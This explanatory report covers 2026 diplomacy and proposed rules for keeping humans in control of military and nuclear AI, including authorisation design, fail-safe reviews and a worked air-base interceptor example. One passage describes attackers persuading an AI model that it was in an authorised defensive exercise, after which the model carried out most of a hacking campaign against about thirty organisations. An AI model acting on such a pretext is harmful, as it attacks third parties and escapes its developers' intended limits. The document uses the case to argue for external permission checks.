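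The three leaders met on 19 November and issued a four-point declaration that did not mention AI. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text. The leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date. Vladimir Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration was not ambitious and that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Russia therefore left Shenzhen without publicly committing to keep AI out of nuclear decisions.

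Trump and Xi also met separately that day. In a television interview on 20 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI. Bessent added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

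Bessent's account covers much more than nuclear weapons, but its wording is looser than the sentence from Lima. A person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it. A leader who wrote an automatic trigger months before a war was involved in the response, and so was the engineer who installed the software. Bessent's two statements also differ, since one covers any military decision and the other covers only major actions. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Without a definition of "major", it is unclear whether the understanding covers an automated cyber attack that cuts off a city's electricity, or a drone that sinks a patrol boat.

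The Lima understanding was also better documented. On the day of Bessent's interview, the United States had not yet published its own account of the Shenzhen talks, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported the Chinese account, in which Xi said the two countries should make sure AI always remains under human control. That is compatible with Bessent's version but much less specific. If an American official later accused China of a breach, the two governments might disagree about what they had promised.

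### What a ban on AI launches leaves out

The table compares how far each promise reaches. Some entries are interpretations, because the governments left the terms undefined.

| Promise | Launch by a machine | Warning and advice | Pre-delegation to officers | Rule-based automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western statement, 2022 | Ruled out | Human involvement in "critical" actions | Allowed | Ruled out for launch |
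| Section 1638, 2024 | Ruled out if it uses AI | Only the checks on orders | Allowed | Not covered |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Probably ruled out | Not covered | Allowed | Probably ruled out for launch |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Opposed if it uses AI | Covered as part of command systems | Allowed | Unclear |
| Trump and Xi, 2026, in Bessent's account | Ruled out if AI acts alone | Unclear | Allowed | Probably not covered |

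None of the promises prevents a president from giving launch authority to officers. Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders would satisfy all of them, and a nuclear version of Iran's 2026 arrangement would too, because a person would still have decided to fire. Requiring a human decision doesn't settle which humans may make it, or on what evidence. North Korea could describe its law on automatic retaliation as human control if officers carry out the strike.

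Promises that mention only AI do not cover rule-based automation. If a government built a fully automatic version of Perimeter from radiation sensors and a few lines of ordinary code, it could truthfully say that the system used no AI, even though no person would decide to launch.

The gap in warning and advice is probably the most important, because governments have practical reasons to use AI there. Suppose a machine-learning model warns of incoming missiles with 94 per cent confidence. A second program recommends a full response and shows the president a four-minute countdown, and she approves the recommendation. A human has controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Biden and Xi promised, but all the evidence she saw came through the machines.

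A government could reach this position gradually, without deciding to abandon human control. One upgrade might combine the radar and satellite displays into a single score. Another might shorten the time for checking that score, because the score had always been right. No single change would break a promise about launch, so neither an adversary nor the government's own lawyers would have an obvious moment to object.

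### American rules for conventional weapons

For conventional weapons, the Pentagon has a more detailed rule, Directive 3000.09, which it reissued in January 2023. The directive covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". An appropriate level of judgement may consist of deciding where to switch the weapon on and for how long. The directive does not require a human to approve each attack, although people often think it does.

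The directive relies mainly on review by senior officials, who must normally approve an autonomous weapon before development begins and again before the armed forces use it. They check, among other things, that it works as intended in realistic conditions and that operators can understand it. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

Some of the systems most relevant to authorisation rules do not need this special review. The directive exempts supervised weapons that defend bases or ships against sudden or very large attacks, as long as the targets are not people. A Patriot battery in automatic mode fits that description fairly well, even though Patriot missiles have hit crewed aircraft. The directive does not cover autonomous cyber tools, including any program that strikes back at hackers by itself.

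The directive binds the Pentagon but not foreign governments, and a defence secretary can rewrite it. Congress might notice a breach, because it has required annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Those reports will matter more if the armed forces use such weapons more. Frudd notes that in September 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

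### The Geneva talks after November 2026

Governments have not yet written international rules for these weapons, though they have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on its legal status, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

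Campaigners wanted the conference to open a year of negotiations on a binding protocol. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) blamed earlier failures on states that had used the treaty's consensus rule to block progress. Under that rule, any of the 128 parties can stop a decision. The talks ran through the night of 20 November, but Russian objections prevented agreement on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

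The parties instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations had refused to accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. It also reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, called the outcome a missed opportunity. The Red Cross also pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN committee vote the month before.

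Even a binding protocol might not cover automatic retaliation. The convention deals with conventional weapons, so automatic nuclear retaliation would fall outside its usual scope. A conventional system might not count as an autonomous weapon, because the definition depends on whether the machine selects its own targets. Suppose officers enter the coordinates of six enemy air bases in peacetime, and a program launches missiles at them when it detects an attack. Because people selected the targets and the machine chose only when to fire, lawyers could argue that this is an ordinary missile with an unusual trigger, even though the machine started the exchange of fire.

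The experts could close this gap by covering systems that begin an attack without a person's order, regardless of who chose the targets. But they would have to exempt air defence, or many governments would have to give up systems they already rely on.

### Why governments resist wider wording

A broad ban on AI in nuclear command might block useful systems, which is one reason to resist it. According to Pravda.Ru, the United States already uses neural networks, a common form of machine learning, to model conflicts, speed up logistics and protect nuclear facilities from cyber attacks. A ban might rule out some of this work, depending on how broadly it defines "command". It might also prevent a government from using software that could make a mistaken launch less likely by spotting a faulty sensor.

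Governments also fear that a rival will ignore the rule. Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted in Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. He was speaking about AI in general, not nuclear launch, and agreed to some limits with Xi the same day. Bessent similarly argued that the United States had to stay ahead in AI but that keeping a person in major military operations had nothing to do with competition. His argument is easier to make about launch than about warning or planning, where faster software may give a military advantage.

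A state that fears decapitation can also object that promising to require human action before every launch confirms that an enemy could prevent retaliation by killing enough people. But none of these promises forbids pre-delegation, so the state could still authorise several dispersed officers to fire. The objection is strongest for a ruler who does not trust his officers with that authority.

Each extra phrase can also reduce the number of countries that sign. In February 2023 the United States published a declaration on military AI that repeated its 2022 nuclear promise almost word for word. The version it opened to other countries that November left out the nuclear sentence, and dozens of governments endorsed it. Negotiators often have to choose between a narrow text with many supporters and a broader one that nuclear-armed states reject, as they did with resolution 80/23.

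### Whether an unverifiable promise can reassure

Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but the images can't show whether a computer needs human approval to launch the missiles. A breach of a rule requiring that approval would probably come to light through a leak, a defector or an accident. That can take years, as it did with the Soviet Perimeter system.

A promise alone may be weak evidence that a state has not automated its nuclear launch. Suppose, as an invented example, that an adversary thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a state has done so. Suppose also that 90 per cent of states without an automated system would promise never to build one, and that 60 per cent of states with one would falsely make the same promise. Hearing the promise should lower the adversary's estimate only to about 7 per cent, while a refusal should raise it to about 31 per cent. The refusal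 is therefore stronger evidence than the promise, at least when most states without such a system are willing to sign. It is much weaker evidence if many of them refuse because they dislike all limits on their forces.

Still, there is a reason to trust a promise not to automate retaliation more than some other promises that can't be verified. A state that secretly keeps fifty forbidden missiles can still use them, but a secret dead hand cannot deter an enemy that doesn't know about it. To deter with one, the state would have to reveal that it had broken its promise.

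Some states might still want the machine to calm their own leaders or guard against mutiny, and neither purpose requires the enemy to know about it. A promise to require a human decision is therefore most believable from a government with well-hidden submarines and trusted officers, which already has the least reason to build such a machine.

A promise can also have effects at home, even if the adversary doesn't believe it. An officer who finds that a new program can launch without a person's approval can cite section 1638 when objecting, and a legislator can ask why the military bought it. These challenges work better where courts, legislatures and journalists can question the armed forces, so outsiders can rely less on a similar pledge from Xi or Putin.

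In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents. If an American warning program malfunctioned and bombers began to disperse, officials could use the channel to explain what had happened. China might not believe them, but it would have more reason to if it already knew which steps in the American procedure required a person. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) therefore argues that security agreements have to turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards.

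## Writing and reviewing authorisation rules in peacetime

Someone has to decide, usually years before a war, how long a launch program should wait for an officer's veto and what it should do if it loses contact with the officer. An engineer cannot work out either answer from a promise to keep humans in control. Some lawyers, officers and arms control advocates want governments to supervise these decisions directly instead of judging the results afterwards.

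### How design settles choices before a war

International law on war mostly deals with the decision to go to war and how the war is fought. In *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (2025), Lubin argued that lawyers should also ask how a state may justly prepare for war, as philosophers and theologians were already doing. His main reason is that military software contains decisions about law and policy. For example, an engineer who sets the score at which a program labels someone a combatant is deciding how much risk civilians will bear.

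Lubin imagines a fleet of drones called Emberstrike. Its developers train the software on past battles, mostly in open countryside, and an army then uses the drones in a crowded city. The software flags people repairing rooftop aerials as threats and produces more alerts than anyone can examine. If it sends 600 alerts an hour to three operators, who must approve every strike, each operator has 18 seconds per alert and starts approving without looking. Humans still approve every strike, but the choice of training data has made their check nearly useless.

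Existing law covers this stage only partly. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review whether new weapons are lawful. The United States, Israel, India and Iran have not joined the protocol. Of the 174 states that have, only a handful have said publicly that they carry out such reviews. It is also unclear whether the duty covers software that isn't itself a weapon. A missile that passed its review ten years ago might therefore not be reviewed again when somebody connects it to an automatic trigger.

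Reviewing a design early does not help much with situations that nobody foresaw. A reviewer who examined Emberstrike at the factory might reasonably have approved it for open country. A rule can partly address this by withdrawing the machine's authority outside the conditions in which engineers tested it. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* describes a map divided into cells, each with its own limit on autonomy for a set period. A drone might have full authority over empty ground and much less near a hospital. But the map will not show changes since its last update, such as a school that has begun treating the wounded.

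### Time to review, and plans that outlast their reasons

In peacetime, reviewers can simulate thousands of attacks, argue about the results and send a program back to its designers. They cannot do this once missiles are in the air. The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that individual operators will not consistently balance the risk of missing real threats against the risk of firing at harmless objects, so someone with legal and political responsibility has to set that balance beforehand.

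The disadvantage of deciding in advance is that decisions go out of date. The American order to attack China along with the Soviet Union stayed in force until 1968, and in 1914 the German staff had only one campaign to offer the Kaiser. An expiry date forces officials to review a rule, although a committee that renews many rules at once will not examine each one closely. Expiry can also leave a gap in a country's defences if the reviewers disagree. To avoid that, the weapons could stay in service after a rule lapses, but a person would have to approve each use.

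The policies that govern the reviews can change quickly too. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, Donald Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomy in weapons. That may be long enough to rewrite the directive, but probably not to retest the weapons developed under the old one.

Secrecy makes it harder to examine a plan and notice that it is out of date, as it did with American pre-delegation. Lubin lists secrecy among the problems his proposal has yet to solve. A legislature could appoint a few outsiders with security clearances, let them see the code and test results, and have them publish only whether a rule passed and when the next review is due. They would need some protection, because a ministry that can withdraw their clearances can discourage them from asking awkward questions.

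### Who answers for the trigger

If an automatic system kills two hundred people by mistake, the duty officer can blame the program. The programmers can say they followed the specification, and the minister who signed it may have retired. Lubin thinks investigators who examined the design phase could trace the deaths to the people who handed authority to the machine. A rule could make this easier by naming who approved the trigger, who set the evidence threshold and who accepted the tests. Whoever renewed the rule would take over responsibility for it, so the original officials would not stay responsible for later uses they could not have foreseen.

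Criminal law would provide little backing. Lubin points out that a war crime must have a link to an armed conflict, which excludes most peacetime design work, and that it is nearly impossible to hold a company criminally liable under international law. Governments would have to rely more on contracts, military discipline and their own courts.

Integrators make many of the important choices. They are the engineers who connect a purchased AI model to sensors, displays and weapons, and they decide which score counts as "confirmed", how long a launcher waits for an answer, and what it does if none comes. They may also be the only people in contact with both the supplier and the users. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that the developers of advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear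 operators do not understand advanced AI.

A routine software update can change the effect of an authorisation rule even if nobody edits the rule. Suppose a base's radar tracks 2,000 harmless objects a day, and a purchased model scores one in 100,000 of them highly enough to count as a missile, causing a false alarm about every 50 days. The supplier then sends an update that is better at finding real missiles but scores one harmless object in 10,000 that highly, so false alarms now come about every five days. The rule should therefore name the version of the model it covers and lapse if the supplier changes it. The integrators would then need a test that takes hours rather than months, or the base would have to go without urgent security fixes.

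### Whether regulation makes automation respectable

Critics could object that official reviews would make dangerous systems look acceptable, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons gives some reason for concern. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* argues that an operator can satisfy the directive by authorising a recommendation after only scanning it. The group wants conditions that make human judgement meaningful, not a ban on autonomy. One approach is to replace the directive's phrase about "appropriate levels" of judgement with specific duties. A table in the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* sets out the human role, the risk and the required engagement for each level of autonomy.

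The objection is weaker for air defence, where crews have used automatic modes for decades. Refusing to regulate those modes would not get rid of them. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown also found that badly written criteria had contributed to the deaths. Automatic nuclear retaliation is different because many governments still treat it as unacceptable. If one country's safety board certified such a system, other countries could cite the certificate when they built their own.

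A review board should therefore be free to reject the idea of a system instead of only suggesting improvements. It could first ask whether better-protected weapons or a few more authorised officers would serve the same purpose.

### Firebreaks and fail-safe reviews

The Arms Control Association wants security agreements to include operational safeguards, and its director proposed some in a speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026). He wants nuclear states to build "firebreaks" into their command systems to prevent any step towards nuclear use without human approval. For example, AI that helps to detect an attack would have no physical connection to launch authority. He would also bar AI-assisted software from choosing nuclear targets, both in peacetime plans and during a nuclear war.

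A missing connection is easier to understand than a promise about software, and an inspector could in principle look for the cable. But the inspector could not rule out someone plugging one in during a crisis. The firebreak also would not stop a president from believing a false warning and ordering a launch herself, so Kimball wants nuclear states to give up plans for prompt retaliation, which would give leaders more time to find a mistake. His proposals are incompatible with the fully automatic end of Wu's continuum, but they would allow pre-delegation to officers.

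The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, favours fail-safe reviews, in which independent experts periodically examine nuclear weapons and related systems for ways that accident, misjudgement or an unauthorised act could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. The experts look for dangers throughout the system, including some that nobody has thought to prohibit, whereas Kimball's firebreaks would permanently remove certain connections.

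AI makes such reviews harder. The organisation says earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central and that engineers can test the technology adequately. All three assumptions may fail for a learned model that advises on warnings and targets. A review every few years could also miss changes to a model that its supplier updates every month, so officials would need to repeat parts of the review after major updates.

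The urgency of this work depends partly on how far AI has spread through nuclear forces. Kimball quotes the commander of American nuclear forces telling Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to his command's mission, particularly for analysing data. His statement can be consistent with the low priority that Scharre and Depp described in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), where they also mention work on protecting nuclear communications from cyber attack. A command can use AI heavily for analysis while keeping it away from launch. The slower pace would give reviewers time to agree on their methods.

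There seems to be no established process or set of metrics yet for judging proposals to expand AI in nuclear command. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2025) reported after a June 2025 workshop that participants knew of none. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* suggests using a maximum acceptable probability of accidental nuclear launch as a uniform safety standard.

A numerical limit would force officials to say how much risk they accept, but confirming from experience that a system met it would take too long. Engineers would have to estimate the risk from the failure rates of individual parts. They can do this reasonably well for a relay that a factory can test a million times, but much less well for a frightened officer or a model facing an attack unlike anything in its training data. Even a rough estimate might show that one sensor accounts for most of the risk.

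### Authority limits inside and outside the software

Other proposals try to control a system's behaviour while it is running. Burak Oktenli's 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, starts from a cyber attack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. Attackers linked to a state persuaded an AI model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise, and the model then did most of the work in a campaign of break-ins against about thirty organisations. Oktenli concludes that a commander should not rely on a model's restraint, because an enemy who controls the model's inputs may be able to overcome it.

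He would put the permission check outside the model, preferably anchored in hardware that the model does not control. Before a dangerous action, the check would hold the system for a fixed time and abort the action if no authorisation arrived. Human involvement would depend on the stakes. A drone might move or collect data on its own, but it would need a person's approval to attack near protected civilian buildings. The check does not rely on knowing how the model works internally, so it suits integrators who bought the model and cannot fully inspect it.

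Oktenli also warns that many harmless-looking steps can add up to serious damage. His design is less convincing on this point, because a check on the final strike may come after the software has moved forces and provoked the enemy. A check on each step would miss the pattern unless it also used a record of the earlier steps.

Aborting by default is sensible for most attacks, because a drone that aborts can usually return later. It is riskier for defence, because the defender may lose the base if an interceptor doesn't fire. For retaliation after the leaders' deaths, aborting by default would restore the decision bottleneck that Wu wants to remove.

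In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, Elise Annett and James Giordano, researchers at the American National Defense University, argue that a check at the end comes too late because, by the time software needs approval, it may have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave the commander little choice. Approving every earlier step would be too slow. They propose SYNTHComm, a model in which engineers build the commander's intentions, legal limits and acceptable risks into the software that makes those earlier choices.

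They describe it with an analogy from signal processing. A(f) is the system's activity at frequency f. Low frequencies represent things that change slowly, such as the mission's purpose, and high frequencies represent quick reactions to local events. A weighting function W(f) strengthens or weakens each frequency, as the sliders on a stereo adjust bass and treble. The weighted activity is the system's actual behaviour, S(f), so in the simplest reading S(f) = W(f)A(f).

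The article does not explain how to measure the frequency of a decision, and its diagram uses S for supervisory constraints instead of behaviour. A weight also only discourages an action and does not forbid it. Suppose a launcher fires when a score reaches 1, and the score is multiplied by 0.2 near a village to discourage firing. An ordinary score of 3 falls to 0.6 and the launcher holds fire, but an unusual score of 10 falls to 2 and it fires. If a commander wants to forbid something, an external check like Oktenli's is more dependable. SYNTHComm is more promising for the many small choices about position and priority that such a check would not detect, and the two could be used together.

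Both designs assume that a government has already decided to use force. Erskine and Miller's project at the Australian National University deals with that earlier decision. Their concerns include officials deferring to a program's advice, and governments being unable to explain to their citizens or other states why the program recommended war. If these concerns are justified, ministers and their advisers need training and independent advice as much as operators do, and a technical check on the launcher would come too late to correct their judgement.

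### A rule for interceptors guarding a base

An invented example shows how some of these ideas work together. An air base has 24 small interceptors to protect it from cruise missiles and drones. The table gives a first draft of the base's authorisation rule.

| Part | First draft |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An object flies faster than 200 metres a second on a path that ends inside the base |
| Evidence required | Radar and a heat-sensing camera both track it, and it sends no friendly identification signal |
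| Holder of authority | The base commander, who may switch on automatic fire for up to twelve hours at a time |
| Limits | Interceptors only, within 10 km of the base, with at most twelve launches before a person releases more |
| Veto | Either of two operators can stop a launch for fifteen seconds, or abort an interceptor in flight |
| Lost communications | If headquarters is silent, the commander's authority runs until it expires. If the operators lose contact with the launchers, automatic fire continues for ten minutes |
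| Expiry | After one year, or when anyone changes the software |
| Test record | 30,000 friendly flights with the launchers disconnected and no false decision to fire |
| Review body | Pilots, air-defence crews, engineers and lawyers from outside the unit and the supplier, with power to suspend the rule |

The time allowed for a veto is short because the radar detects low-flying objects at a distance of 25 km, which gives 100 seconds' warning of a cruise missile travelling at 250 metres a second.

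| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 100 | Radar detects the missile |
| 80 | The camera confirms it and an alarm sounds |
| 65 | The first interceptor launches unless an operator stops it |
| 37 | The interceptor reaches the missile |
| 35 | Last chance to launch a second interceptor |

Suppose each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target. Firing two interceptors at each of ten missiles would let 0.4 missiles through on average. If the operators had 45 seconds to stop the launch instead of 15, there would be time for only one shot at each missile, and two would get through on average. The drafters would accept an average of 1.6 more hits for 30 more seconds of checking. A slow drone leaves about six minutes for a decision, so the rule requires a person to approve firing at it.

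The test record limits a different risk, that the software will fire on a friendly aircraft. After 30,000 friendly flights without an error, the reviewers can be 95 per cent confident that it would do so on fewer than one flight in 10,000. At 60 flights a day, the base can collect that many in 500 days. No state could test a nuclear launch rule on anything comparable. But one error in 10,000 flights would mean a wrong launch about every five and a half months if automatic fire were always on. If the commander used it for only ten days a year, there would be one about every seventeen years, before subtracting the mistakes that operators catch. The tests also take place on ordinary days, and the software may do worse when an enemy is jamming the radar.

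### A real attack, a spoofed signal and a lost link

Suppose the attack is real and ten cruise missiles arrive together. The first ten interceptors destroy eight of them on average, leaving two launches under the limit for the two survivors. But there is a 32 per cent chance that three or more missiles survive the first round. The launchers then reach their limit with only seconds left, and nobody has time to release more. Raising the limit to sixteen reduces the chance of this to less than one in a thousand and still leaves eight interceptors for a later attack. The drafters set the limit to prevent waste, and they could have found that it was too low only by doing a calculation of this kind.

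An enemy spoofs the radar with false echoes that look like ten missiles. The camera detects no hot engines, so the launchers hold fire and the operators get a warning. The enemy then places the false echo of a missile in the same direction as a transport aircraft coming in to land, where the camera does detect hot engines. A single camera can't measure distance, so it can't show that the aircraft is flying much more slowly than the supposed missile. If the aircraft's identification equipment has also failed, as the Tornado's did in 2003, the draft rule permits the launch, and the operators have 43 seconds from the alarm to save the crew.

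Two cameras a few kilometres apart could calculate the object's position and speed, so the reviewers should require both. In thick fog, when the cameras see little, a person would have to approve each launch. The reviewers should also consider the opposite trick, where a real missile copies a friendly identification signal, because the launchers would not fire at it under the draft. When an object flies like a missile but sends a friendly signal, the software should refer the decision to an operator, as Oktenli recommends when there is reason to doubt a system's inputs.

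Suppose saboteurs cut the cable between the operators and the launchers while automatic fire is on. Oktenli's default would stop the launchers from firing, which may be what the saboteurs want. Under the draft, the launchers can keep firing for ten minutes, within the distance and launch limits stored in their computers. Nobody can veto a mistake during that time, so the base also needs a way to warn its own pilots. It could broadcast a radio signal that stops if the cable fails, and order pilots to stay away whenever they cannot hear it.

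The operators then have to drive to a backup post beside the launchers. If the drive takes fifteen minutes, an enemy who waits eleven minutes after cutting the cable finds the base undefended. The drafters can station a crew closer or extend automatic fire to fifteen minutes, but the second option would lengthen the time in which no one can veto a shot. If automatic fire was off when the cable failed, it should stay off, because otherwise a digger that cut the cable by accident could switch on a weapon the commander had chosen to leave off.

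### What to publish

The base should publish the boundaries of the area in which it may fire automatically, so that airlines and neighbouring armed forces can avoid it. It can also announce that the defences work without headquarters, since an enemy who knows this has less to gain from attacking headquarters first. The launch limit and the fifteen-minute period should stay secret. An enemy who knew the launch limit could send sixteen cheap decoys ahead of the real missiles, and one who knew about the fifteen-minute period could cut the cable, stop the operators from reaching the backup post and wait fifteen minutes.

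For the threat of retaliation to deter an enemy, the enemy has to know roughly which acts would bring a response and how severe it would be. Suppose a state will retaliate automatically if ten missiles land on its territory. If it publishes that number, an enemy can fire nine without triggering retaliation. If it says only that it will answer "a major missile attack", an enemy that considers every threshold from one to ten equally likely will see a 50 per cent chance that five missiles would trigger retaliation. The vaguer wording therefore deters more small attacks. But an enemy that guesses the threshold is twenty may fire twelve and start a war it had meant to avoid. It is safer for a state to keep the details of its sensors and waiting times secret than to conceal what kind of attack triggers a response.

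Governments have so far published mostly general principles. Kimball quotes national reports to a 2026 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which Russia said that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces, and the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for presidential decisions "to initiate or terminate" nuclear use. These statements would not help an attacker, but they leave unclear which steps require a person.

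Kimball proposes that nuclear states report regularly to a standing group of government experts on the AI tools in their command systems and the measures they have taken to reduce the danger. For instance, a state could tell the group, without identifying its radars, that no warning program can send a launch command. The experts could not easily confirm this. Lin (2025) stresses how hard it is to verify agreements on AI and recommends that states manage the risks by imposing limits on themselves. Such a limit can prevent an accident even if no adversary believes it exists.

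Test failures are harder to handle. If the base's cameras mistake transport aircraft for missiles in certain weather, an enemy could exploit a report of the fault, but allied pilots need to know about it before they next come in to land. Even complete secrecy from the enemy would not have saved the British airmen whom an allied Patriot crew killed in 2003. The base could warn pilots privately at once, give the review body the full record, and publish a summary after engineers have fixed the fault.
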